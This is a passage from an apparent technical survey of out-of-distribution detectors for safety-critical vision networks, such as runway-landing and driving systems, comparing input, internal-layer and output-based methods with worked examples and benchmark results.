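None of these methods reliably recognises that a digger on a runway is a problem, but a vision-language model might. Developers train such models on huge collections of pictures and text, and a user can ask one in plain words whether anything in a scene makes it unsafe to continue. The model needs nothing from the monitored network. But it also has no record of that network's training data, so its alarm means that a scene is odd or dangerous by general standards, not necessarily that it is unlike the training data.

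The recent evidence comes from driving rather than aviation. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) proposed using vision-language models (VLMs) as a safety net while a car is driving, and tested the idea on real driving data. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) cut the response time of a seven-billion-parameter model to about half a second, roughly 50 times faster than the unoptimised version, by storing its weights in a compact 4-bit format. Their design runs the model once or twice a second alongside the main control software. At one frame per second, a hazard that appears just after a frame can go undetected for about 1.5 seconds, made up of one second until the next frame and half a second for the model's response. A car at 100 km/h travels about 42 metres in that time. The choice of 4-bit format was also critical,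 because with a different one the model's recall, the share of anomalies it caught, was only 10.6%.

Accuracy is still modest. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) had a model predict what a car ought to do in a scene, then compared the prediction with what the car did. On 235 artificially generated clips, this caught 77% of the anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 12%. Giving the model only the video and asking for a verdict in one step caught 54%, with a false-alarm rate of 7%. The two-step version needs the car's movements as well as the video. The team argues that an unusual scene isn't enough evidence on its own, because a car can behave well or badly in it.

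A model's direct answers can be much worse than that. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested two models on unfamiliar scenarios in a driving simulator. Judging from its figures, the models' direct answers identified about 5% and 39% of the unsafe cases. Training a small scoring function on the models' internal representations and calibrating its threshold raised both to nearly 90%. However, the calibration method assumes that examples are interchangeable, which is not true of successive frames from one drive.

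Different models also disagree. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested four language models on written descriptions of driving scenes. For one scene, three models gave 5%, 6% and 10% confidence that something was anomalous, and the fourth gave 90%. All four date from 2024 or earlier and worked from text, so the spread is weak evidence about the newest models that process pictures directly. Given this spread, a developer still can't assume that any capable model will be suitable.

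### False alarms on pictures the network handles well

An input-reading detector does not measure how well the monitored network handles an unusual picture. If developers replaced a runway network with a more robust one trained on the same pictures, the image-statistics check would reject the same frames, but more of those rejections would be mistakes. Under the heaviest fog in Dario and colleagues' test, the check rejected correct predictions on two thirds of all the pictures.

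The same gap appears in control systems that don't use images. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of the new settings, the likelihood of the cart's movements dropped sharply while the pole stayed safely upright. The team prefers to predict whether the system is about to break a stated safety limit, such as a pole angle of 12°, whether or not the situation is familiar. Their method assumes error-free knowledge of the system's state, which a landing system that relies on its camera for position doesn't have.

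An input-reading detector can also miss failures because it ignores the network. Hodge and colleagues describe three traffic signs that a car built for Europe might not recognize: a Chinese sign, a rare sign that appears in only a few training pictures, and a sign that the network failed to learn because of how its developers set up the training. A detector that can interpret the content of the input might detect the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one. The third sign may be common in the training data, in which case nothing in the picture would look unusual.

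## What can a detector see in the network's internal layers?

A detector that reads internal layers compares a new picture's activations with those from the training pictures. Training makes activations respond to whatever helps the network do its task, so they can depend on what a picture shows as well as on how bright or sharp it is. The digger on the closed runway hardly changes the picture's overall brightness, but it could change some activations a lot if the network has learned features that respond to such an object.

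Most detectors first shrink the data. A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. Pooling replaces each grid with one number, usually its average or its maximum. Valentin and colleagues' landing network processes the picture in patches, and averaging over the 256 patches leaves 384 numbers per picture. In the formulas below, h is the pooled list.

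### Averages, neighbours and boxes

The Mahalanobis distance, which Torens and colleagues apply to four image properties, also works on activations. For a classifier, developers run the training pictures through the network and calculate the average activations μ_c for each class c, along with one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The score is the distance to the nearest class average:

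S(x) = min_c √[(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)]

Networks without classes need only one average. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes this version for networks that summarise or translate text, and it would also suit a network whose only class is "runway". The formula assumes that the activations form a bell-shaped cloud around each average, but they may not. If clear and hazy approaches form two separate clusters, their common average lies in the gap between them, where the score is lowest even though no training picture is nearby.

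A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape. It stores the activations of the training pictures and measures the distance to the k-th nearest:

S(x) = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

With k greater than 1, a single odd training picture is not enough to make a similar new one look normal. The detector needs memory to store the training pictures' activations and time to search them. Storing 384 activations for each of the 6,410 training pictures that Dario and colleagues used would take about 10 megabytes, which is manageable, but the memory needed grows with the training set.

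A box monitor records the lowest value aⱼ and the highest value bⱼ that each activation took on the training pictures, and raises an alarm if any activation leaves its range:

hⱼ < aⱼ or hⱼ > bⱼ for at least one j

This takes two comparisons per activation, and an engineer can see which activation caused the alarm. However, long lists of activations cause false alarms. If a new frame comes from the same distribution as 6,410 training pictures, the chance that it sets a new high or low on any one activation is 2 in 6,411. Over 384 activations, this averages 0.12 new highs or lows per frame, so up to 12% of normal frames could raise an alarm. Developers can widen the ranges by a margin, but the detector will then accept more unusual frames. The runway monitor of Dario and colleagues avoids most of this problem because it checks the logits, which are a much shorter list.

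Five invented training pictures show how the three tests differ. Their pairs of activations are (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 5) and (5, 4). Both activations average 3 and range from 1 to 5, and they tend to rise together. The covariance matrix has 2 on its diagonal and 1.6 elsewhere, so a point whose activations differ from their averages by a and b has a squared Mahalanobis distance of (2a² + 2b² − 3.2ab)/1.44. No training point has a Mahalanobis distance above 1.6, so a limit of 3 leaves a generous margin. The nearest-neighbour test uses k = 2 and a limit of 2.4, slightly above the largest value among the training points.

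| New point | Box from 1 to 5 | Mahalanobis distance (limit 3) | Distance to second-nearest point (limit 2.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 4.5) | Accepted | 3.4, rejected | 2.5, rejected |
| (5.5, 5.5) | Rejected | 1.9, accepted | 1.6, accepted |

The box monitor accepts (1.5, 4.5), despite its odd combination of values, because it checks each value against a separate range, as in the brightness and saturation example. It rejects (5.5, 5.5), which lies just beyond the training points in the direction they spread, while the other two tests accept it. Fitting a smaller box to each cluster of training points would make the monitor reject (1.5, 4.5) as well.

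All three methods need the training pictures at least once, but a developer who buys a finished network may not have them. *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning* (Begon and Geurts, 2021) describes a partial substitute. Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which store the mean and spread that each channel had during training. After a layer has subtracted the stored mean and divided by the stored spread, a normal picture should give channel averages close to 0. One of the paper's scores is the mean of the squared channel averages. Three channels that average 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 give a score of 0.02, and if the last average rises to 1.5, the score rises to 0.77. Without normal pictures, though, a developer can't measure the false-alarm rate, which makes it hard to choose a threshold, and can't find out which layer works best.

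### Early or late layers?

Most detectors of the late 2010s used the output of the second-to-last layer. Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) argued in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* that this was the wrong layer. Training pushes it to separate the classes, so normal pictures form one cluster per class, and a detector has to find OOD pictures among these clusters. At an earlier layer, all the normal pictures might form a single cluster, which would be easier to enclose.

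To find such a layer, the team pooled each layer's activations and fitted each set with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal examples using only those examples. They then measured the error at each layer with a set of OOD pictures and kept the layer with the lowest error. For two versions of VGG-16, a 16-layer network, that was the second convolutional layer or the first pooling layer. For a 44-layer ResNet, it was the thirteenth residual layer when the training set was CIFAR-10 and the ninth when it was CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

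The early-layer detector gave large gains on the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. With the threshold set to reject 5% of normal pictures, it missed 8% of pictures from TinyImageNet, while maximum softmax probability missed 36%, ODIN 20%, and the Mahalanobis distance 68%. The Mahalanobis detector used the logits, so its result is little evidence of how Mahalanobis distances perform at other layers. The thirteenth residual layer was best for all four OOD collections that the team tried on this network, which suggests that its advantage was not specific to one collection.

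Two details weaken the case for early layers. Three of those four collections consist of larger photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, which can leave traces in fine detail, so an early layer may have detected the resizing rather than the unfamiliar content. The layers were also not always early. A ResNet of this type and depth normally has 21 residual blocks, so if the team counted blocks, the thirteenth is past the middle.

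More recent comparisons gave different results. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tested the layers of several architectures one at a time and found that detection worked best near the final layer in most architectures. Earlier layers occasionally did better, such as layer 3 of one network under one measure, but this depended on the architecture. For classifiers, however, the experiment applied the network's final classification step to each intermediate layer. Developers train that step on the last layer's activations, so it may work badly on earlier ones even if they contain useful information. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of reading early layers than against using early layers at all.

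*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) measured how well a detector could perform if its designer knew in advance which layer to use. Under this condition, intermediate layers of an 18-layer ResNet detected covariate shift clearly better than the output logits did. The first layers, which respond to edges and local brightness, were good candidates. But different kinds of OOD data produced their strongest responses in different layers, and choosing a layer without this advance knowledge remained difficult. Some of the best layers also gave OOD images the scores that normal images should have had. Such a layer is useful only if the designer knows to reverse its scores, and discovering this requires OOD examples.

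Medical imaging offers a more controlled test, because researchers can add an artefact to an otherwise ordinary scan. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) did this with several kinds of synthetic artefact and measured the Mahalanobis distance at different depths. The best layer depended on the kind of artefact, so no single layer or fixed combination of layers was best for all of them. For runways, this suggests that a layer chosen because it detects sensor noise may be poor at detecting diggers. Changes in the content of the picture, known as semantic shift, may be harder to detect at any depth. According to the survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), researchers commonly find that Mahalanobis methods do poorly on semantic shift, and in one comparison they performed much worse on chest X-rays than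 on natural photographs.

### Reading all the layers

If the best layer depends on the anomaly, a designer can monitor several layers instead of choosing one. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance* found that separate detectors at several depths were more robust to different artefacts. False alarms from these detectors can add up, as they do for separate image statistics, so each detector needs a stricter threshold than it would alone.

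The alternative is to combine the layers' scores into one, for example by adding them. The medical survey reports that the Mahalanobis score of a convolutional layer grows in proportion to its number of channels, so in a plain sum a layer with 512 channels would count about eight times as much as one with 64. Some researchers prevent this by dividing each layer's score by its number of channels.

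Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, follow a picture through the whole network. At each layer ℓ they calculate how far the activations extend in the direction of the class averages, weighting each class by the softmax probability that the network gives it. After rescaling, this produces a list of scores φ_ℓ, one per layer and one for the logits, which they call the picture's trajectory. The detector multiplies each score by ū_ℓ, the average for the training pictures at that layer, and adds up the results:

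s(x) = Σ_ℓ φ_ℓ(x) ū_ℓ

The detector flags a picture when its total is low. Suppose the average trajectory over three layers is (0.5, 0.6, 0.8). A new picture with (0.5, 0.6, 0.7) gets 1.17, and one that starts normally and then fades, with (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), gets 0.65. But a picture with the abnormal trajectory (0.9, 0.6, 0.45) also gets 1.17, because the total is a weighted sum. A high value at one layer can offset a low value at another, and the order of the layers has no effect on the result.

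On DenseNet-121, a convolutional network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, this score had an average AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.905 for the same calculation on the second-to-last layer alone. The gain was largest for pictures of textures, where AUROC rose from 0.907 to 0.975, but for pictures of unfamiliar species AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.928. This fits the idea that earlier layers carry information about surface detail and later ones about content. Other ways of combining the layers did worse than the second-to-last layer alone. A one-class support vector machine on the trajectories reached 0.870, and the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.801.

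The type of network mattered at least as much as the number of layers. On a 50-layer ResNet, the trajectory method averaged 0.945, while the Mahalanobis distance on the second-to-last layer scored 0.635. On a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.882 and the trajectory method 0.868. A developer who replaces the monitored network therefore can't assume that the best detector for the old network will suit the new one.

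*DNN Layers Features Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kibinda-Moukengue, Baussard and Beauseroy, 2025) combines probabilities instead. Its method, DROOD, takes the strongest response in each channel and estimates how typical that response is of each class. For each layer, it calculates the input picture's average distance to the five nearest training pictures and converts this into a p-value, the share of normal validation pictures that lie further away. It then multiplies the p-values of all the layers and flags the picture if the product is small.

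Multiplying p-values is correct only if the layers are independent, and Dadalto and colleagues found that the layers' scores are strongly correlated. If ten layers repeat the same mildly unusual p-value of 0.3, the product is about 0.000006, which seems to be overwhelming evidence but may be one observation counted ten times. They set the threshold from the false-alarm rate on validation pictures. This corrects the overall rate, but the product is still not a true probability.

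DROOD's reported AUROC, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a 34-layer ResNet, averaged 0.992 over four OOD datasets, against 0.961 for a Mahalanobis detector and 0.925 for ODIN. On CIFAR-100, whose images most closely resemble the normal ones, it was 0.971. Dadalto and colleagues tested six methods on the same CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pairing with an 18-layer ResNet, and all six scored between 0.88 and 0.90. The networks differ, but the gap is wide enough that DROOD's results need independent replication before a designer relies on the method.

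### Information that later layers discard

If two pictures produce identical activations at some layer, any score calculated from those activations is the same for both. So if one picture is normal and the other is not, no detector at that layer or any later one can distinguish them.

The same reasoning shows that, in general, an ideal detector loses nothing by reading an earlier layer. Each layer calculates its activations from those of the layer before, so h₂ = g(h₁) for some function g. A detector D that reads h₂ produces the score D(g(h₁)), which can also be calculated from h₁. Every detector at the later layer therefore has an equally good counterpart at the earlier one, and repeating the step leads back to the input. The argument requires that all the data passes through the earlier reading point. Many networks have skip connections, which carry data around a group of layers, and a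 detector that reads inside the group misses that data.

The ideal detector in the proof may have to contain a copy of the network's own layers, but real detectors such as brightness checks and ordinary autoencoders do not. The size of raw pictures is also a problem. A covariance matrix for 384 activations has about 74,000 different entries, while one for the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour picture has about 11 billion. With only 6,410 training pictures, the larger matrix has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis formula can't be applied without further assumptions. Distances between raw pictures are also misleading, since moving a runway sideways by a few pixels changes many pixel values without changing anything important in the scene.

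Hofmann and colleagues' experiments with text show both effects. Their network has an encoder, which turns an article into activations, and a decoder, which uses these to write a summary. An ideal detector would therefore do at least as well on the encoder as on the decoder. In the experiments, the better location depended on the detector. The Mahalanobis distance did better on the encoder, with an average AUROC of 0.884 against 0.860 on the decoder, but the nearest-neighbour method did better on the decoder, with 0.885 against 0.804 on the encoder.

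Discarding information can improve a detector in practice. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) compared many methods that use the second-to-last layer or the output, and found that keeping only the directions in which the activations vary most improved several of them. This step can't add information, so the gain presumably comes from removing noise that the methods handled badly.

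Pooling also discards information, which matters for small objects. In a toy example from Hofmann and colleagues, each input has two items with two activations each. In a normal input, one item lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In an OOD input, they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of input average about (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the averages cannot distinguish them, even though the individual items differ.

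Averaging over patches can dilute the effect of the digger, as averaging over pixels does. If the digger shifts an activation by 10 units in one of the landing network's 256 patches and no others, the average shifts by only 0.04. Hofmann and colleagues use a weighted average instead, with weights learned from normal data, so that the score can depend on a few informative items. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal articles, their method missed 5% of OOD articles on average when applied to the summariser's encoder, while the Mahalanobis distance on plain averages missed 40%. In translation the gain was much smaller, with a miss rate of 70% compared with 77% for the best earlier method. These results are for text, so a landing team would have to repeat the test on patches.

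One experiment supports the claim that later layers lose useful information. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) trained new classifiers on the activations of different layers and tested them on shifted data. Across six datasets, the best intermediate layer was generally more accurate than the last layer. The experiment measured accuracy on unfamiliar data rather than the ability to detect it, and picking the best of many layers after the test favours the intermediate ones. Still, the intermediate layers must have contained the information their classifiers used.

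### When different pictures become the same

Feature collapse is the extreme case of this loss, where a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same activations as familiar ones. Some loss is deliberate, because a network that has to find runways in any light works better if it ignores the colour of the grass. Similarly, a classifier trained to separate cats from dogs doesn't need a feature that distinguishes dogs from foxes. The training objective rewards correct answers on the training pictures, but not keeping information that would only help a detector.

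Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, treats feature collapse as a separate certification topic, alongside uncertainty, OOD detection and adversarial attacks. He proposes a test in which developers withhold part of the training data, train the network on the rest and check that the withheld part doesn't collapse. For example, a team developing a landing system could withhold every approach at dusk and check whether the activations for dusk stay distinct from those for daylight. Passing would give little evidence about whether the activations for snow or diggers also stay distinct. If the team later retrains with the dusk images included, the aircraft will carry a different network from the one that passed.

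Other methods try to prevent collapse during training. They aim for a bi-Lipschitz network, which keeps the distance between activations within fixed multiples of the distance between inputs:

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

The lower limit, with L₁ above zero, stops different inputs from merging, and the upper limit stops tiny differences from growing out of proportion. One technique discourages collapse, without ruling it out, by penalizing the network during training when its activations change too little or too much as the input changes.

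Another technique uses residual blocks, which add a correction to their input, so that the output is x + r(x). Developers limit the weights so that the correction can't change by more than a fraction c of the change in the input, with c below 1. Each block then multiplies the distance between two inputs by at least 1 − c and at most 1 + c. If c = 0.9, these limits are 0.1 and 1.9 for one block, and 0.1¹⁰ and 1.9¹⁰ for ten. Two pictures could therefore move ten billion times closer together or about 600 times further apart without breaking the guarantee. Distances may typically change far less than this, but developers would have to show that by measurement.

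A lower limit that covers every possible input is also mathematically impossible once the network has reduced the data this much, because no continuous function from 150,528 pixel values to 384 activations can keep all different pictures apart. Developers can at most aim to keep realistic pictures apart. Even then, distance between pixels is a poor measure of danger. The digger changes the pixels less than light haze does, so a network that preserved pixel distance would also represent the digger as the smaller difference.

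Feature collapse is easily confused with neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of classifiers. In neural collapse, the activations of each class gather tightly around their average, and the class averages spread out at equal angles. This is a property of the training classes and doesn't directly describe where unfamiliar pictures land. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use measures of neural collapse to explain which detectors suit which networks. They conclude that the activations a network has learned largely determine how well detection works, which limits how much a better formula can help.

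### Is the detector at fault, or the network?

A layer-reading detector can fail because the layer lacks the necessary information or because the detector doesn't use information that is there. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) separates the two cases with a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both normal and OOD activations to tell them apart. A probe can't be used as a detector in service because it needs OOD examples in advance. But if even a probe can't separate the two groups, a detector without labels has little chance.

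Their networks predict physical properties of crystals from the arrangement of the atoms. The team trained four types of network on five properties, each time leaving out a group of materials, such as all nitrides or all crystals with a cubic structure. They split the materials in 15 ways, and 264 combinations of network type, property and split had enough data. They then applied 15 detectors, including Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and ViM, to the second-to-last layer. All of them performed close to chance, with average AUROCs between 0.496 and 0.531. The probe results explain part of this failure.

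| Predicted property | Probe AUROC | Average AUROC of the 15 detectors | Where the team places the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.522 | Detectors |
| Shear modulus (resistance to twisting) | 0.600 | 0.524 | Detectors |
| Bulk modulus (resistance to compression) | 0.494 | 0.504 | Network |
| Formation energy | 0.500 | 0.500 | Network |
| Vibration frequency | 0.499 | 0.502 | Network |

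Results varied widely around the averages of 0.6. The probe did better than chance at the 1% significance level in 16 of 56 combinations for refractive index and 16 of 60 for shear modulus, and it separated some groups almost perfectly. For the other three properties, significant results were about as rare as expected by chance. A more flexible probe gave nearly the same results, so the simplicity of the first probe is unlikely to explain the weak results.

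The team's explanation is that refractive index depends strongly on which elements a material contains, so the network has to keep that information. For bulk modulus, coarse quantities such as density and average bond stiffness may be enough, so the network can drop the rest. In a further analysis that supports this explanation, the probe stayed within 0.02 of chance for the three properties where it had failed, even when the left-out materials differed substantially in composition from the normal ones. The difference was present in the input, but the probe could no longer detect it in the activations, which is consistent with the information argument.

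The evidence that the detectors are at fault is weaker. The probe's lead shrinks to 0.03 and 0.04 when it is measured against the best single detector instead of the average, below the 0.05 that the team requires to blame the detectors. Low scores also did little harm in 111 of the 264 combinations, where the network was at least as accurate on the left-out materials as on the normal ones. In the other 153, the best detector's AUROC tended to rise with the damage, by about 0.18 for each doubling of the error ratio. Even so, rejecting the cases that the detectors flagged removed at most 37% of the error that an ideal choice of rejections would have removed.

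Seven of the networks collapsed with one random starting point, giving exactly the same activations for every material, but trained normally with two others, although the design and data were the same each time. No detector could have worked on the collapsed copies. A team that certifies a network therefore has to check the particular trained copy it will install.

A network that predicts the positions of runway corners outputs quantities, as the crystal networks do, unlike the networks in most detection benchmarks. Its activations need not form the class clusters on which many detectors rely. A landing team could use the same kind of probe by adding artificial fog to pictures kept out of training, training the probe on one layer and checking whether it separates foggy frames from clear ones. If the probe fails, they should try an earlier layer or the input. If the probe succeeds but the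 detector fails, a different formula or form of pooling may help at the same layer. The probe can only test for conditions that the team can photograph or simulate, which is easier for fog than for unforeseen objects.

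## What can a detector see in the network's output?

A detector at the output reads the few numbers that the network passes to the rest of the system. A classifier with three classes outputs three logits, whereas the landing network has 384 activations for each patch. Logits take little time or memory to read, and many scores based on them need no training pictures. But logits can't contain more information about the picture than the layers that produced them, so designers either use them more carefully or collect more than one output.

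### Confidence and energy

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability. For logits z₁ to z_K, softmax gives class i the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and the detector raises an alarm if the largest probability is too low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed this as a baseline and warned that the probability is misleading when viewed in isolation. The score can still rank pictures usefully, even if a value of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance of being right.

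Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a network gives the logits (10, 0, 0) for a clear runway and (3, −7, −7) for a strange scene. In both cases the top logit is 10 above the others, so the confidence is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 2), or about 0.9999, and a detector that reads only this confidence can't distinguish the two pictures.

The energy score keeps the overall size of the logits:

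E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The clear runway has an energy of about −10 and the strange scene about −3. Higher energy suggests an OOD picture, so a threshold of −6 would separate them. In a real example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), a network trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The log of the confidence is the energy plus the top logit: log(max pᵢ) = E(x) + max zᵢ. Normal pictures tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit than OOD pictures, so adding the two partly cancels the difference that a detector needs.

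Normal training lowers the energy of the training pictures by raising the logit of the correct class. It is not designed to raise the energy of other pictures, so OOD pictures tend to have higher energy, but this is not guaranteed. On six OOD collections, with the threshold set to reject 5% of normal pictures, energy cut the average miss rate from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell for textures and house numbers. Liu and colleagues reduced the miss rate to 3% by also training the network on a large collection of unrelated photographs, but this produces a different network and requires suitable OOD examples.

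For a runway detector with one class and a single logit z per box, the energy score adds nothing to the usual confidence. The confidence, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises with z, and the energy, −log(1 + eᶻ), falls with z. Ranking the boxes from highest to lowest confidence therefore gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest energy.

### What ODIN and ReAct add

Besides altering the picture, ODIN divides every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax. The alteration follows the direction that raises the resulting top probability S:

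x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient (how S responds to each pixel) and ε is the size of the change. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, found that the change tends to raise the score of normal pictures more than that of OOD ones. At T = 1 the score depends mostly on the closest rival class, while at T = 1,000 it depends on the average gap between the top logit and the others. Raising the temperature does not restore the information that softmax discards, so the logits (10, 0, 0) and (3, −7, −7) still both score 0.336 at T = 1,000.

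In one test on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced the miss rate from 34.7% to 4.3% at a 5% false-alarm rate. Its developers chose T and ε separately for each OOD collection, using 1,000 pictures from that collection. They report that the choice of tuning pictures seemed unimportant, but a team building a landing system may have no suitable ones. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) avoids this problem by choosing ε without OOD data.

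*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) deals with a different cause of overconfidence. It reports that OOD pictures often produce a few very large activations in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, and it proposes clipping large activations before the last layer. In a made-up example, a logit is the sum of three activations, which are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 for a normal picture and 0.1, 0.2 and 6 for an OOD picture. The normal picture's logit is 2.4 and the OOD picture's is 6.3. Clipping the activations at 1 leaves the normal picture's logit at 2.4 and reduces the OOD picture's to 1.3.

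ReAct clips activations at the value that 90% of normal activations stay below. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, adding ReAct to the energy score cut the average miss rate from 58% to 31%, with 5% false alarms. The result depends heavily on the clipping limit, since clipping at the 65th percentile instead raised the miss rate to 75%.

### Confident answers far from the training data

Many image networks use ReLU, an operation that replaces negative activations with zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that if an input is multiplied by a larger and larger number, the network's confidence generally approaches 1. The scaled input eventually stays in one region, where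 each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit unless two classes have identical rates.

For example, suppose the logits are z₁ = 2α + 1 and z₂ = α + 3. At α = 2 they are equal and the confidence is 0.5. At α = 12 they are 25 and 15, and the confidence is 0.99995, although the input is much further from the training data.

Hein and colleagues conclude that methods that use a classifier's output can't identify these inputs. That is true of softmax confidence, but whether it is true of energy depends on the direction. In the example, energy falls from about −5.7 to −25, so the distant input looks even more normal. If the logits were −α and −2α instead, the confidence would still approach 1, but the energy would rise with α and trigger an alarm.

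Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to camera pictures, because pixel values have an upper limit. Networks can still be overconfident on real pictures, because training optimizes them to separate their training classes and leaves their outputs for other inputs largely unconstrained. A classifier that distinguishes runways from taxiways by their white markings might confidently label a motorway as a runway.

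One remedy is to train the network to give every class equal probability on noise pictures. Hein and colleagues found that this also lowered its confidence on unrelated photographs. Another remedy is to add an extra class to the output. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitable one prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. That guarantee would not help much with the digger on the closed runway, because the digger changes only a few pixels of an otherwise familiar picture.

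### Do the rankings hold across networks?

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests 21 detectors on eight networks, using OOD images found in ImageNet's own validation set. The table gives the AUROC of three of the detectors.

| Network | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Energy with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.718 | 0.715 | 0.545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.737 | 0.716 | 0.728 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 0.735 | 0.708 | 0.721 |
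| SwinV2-B | 0.717 | 0.691 | 0.707 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.762 |
| EVA02-L | 0.744 | 0.689 | 0.704 |
| DINOv2-g | 0.757 | 0.770 | 0.771 |
| DINOv3-7B | 0.753 | 0.792 | 0.793 |

The first three of the eight networks are convolutional, and the rest are transformers. Maximum softmax probability, the oldest of the three scores, has the highest AUROC on five of the eight networks. ReAct does far worse than plain energy on ResNet50, the type of network on which Sun and colleagues reported their largest gain on ImageNet.

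The ranking also depends on the measure. FPR95 is the error rate on one group of pictures when the threshold classifies 95% of the other group correctly (papers differ on which group is which). By this measure, energy beats maximum softmax probability on seven of the eight networks. No combination of detector and network had an FPR95 below 64.4%, so none of the 21 methods would be much use on these pictures at that threshold. Scores from the Mahalanobis family, which are computed from the network's internal layers, were the best or within 2.3 points of the best on every network.

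The OpenOOD benchmark is easier. It divides its test sets into near-OOD, which resemble the normal classes, and far-OOD, which differ more (Genç et al., 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*). *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for Swin-T, a transformer trained on ImageNet. On the near sets, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.718 on SSB-Hard and 0.817 on NINCO. On the far sets, it had 0.899 on iNaturalist (plants and animals), 0.833 on Textures and 0.858 on OpenImage-O. GEN, a score based on the entropy of the softmax probabilities, cut the average FPR95 from 57.9% to 45.0%. ASH, which alters activations as ReAct does, had an average AUROC of 0.454, worse than guessing.

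ReAct's results vary between networks on OpenOOD too. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports an average AUROC for ReAct of 0.779 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, 0.809 on ConvNeXt-Base and 0.843 on EfficientNet-B0, all trained on ImageNet. ReAct relies on OOD pictures causing unusually large activations, which may not happen in some networks.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used statistical tests to find groups of methods that tied for best. On a convolutional network, the energy score and the maximum logit were often in the top group for near-OOD images, but methods that use the geometry of the activations did better as the images became less similar to the training data. On a transformer, the leading methods used gradients or reconstructed the activations.

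The ranking of detectors can change with the data, even when the network stays the same. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) applied the same detectors to one version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. When the normal pictures were everyday photographs and the OOD ones came from iNaturalist, energy had an AUROC of 0.985 and maximum softmax probability 0.879. On microscope pictures of tissue, these fell to 0.436 and 0.299, so both scores tended to rate familiar tissue as stranger than unfamiliar tissue. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.796 on the tissue pictures. A small labelled sample from the new domain was enough to identify most of the reversed detectors, but it has to include OOD examples. Runways seen from the air are also a specialised domain, so a team building a landing system can't rely on a ranking from everyday photographs.

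### Disagreement between several answers

An ensemble runs several separately trained networks on the same picture. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. Designers can measure disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

D = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Suppose two networks give the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 1 bit, while each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the difference, D, is 0.53 bits. If both networks give (0.5, 0.5), D is zero. The average prediction is the same in both cases, but in the second, both predictions indicate that the picture is ambiguous.

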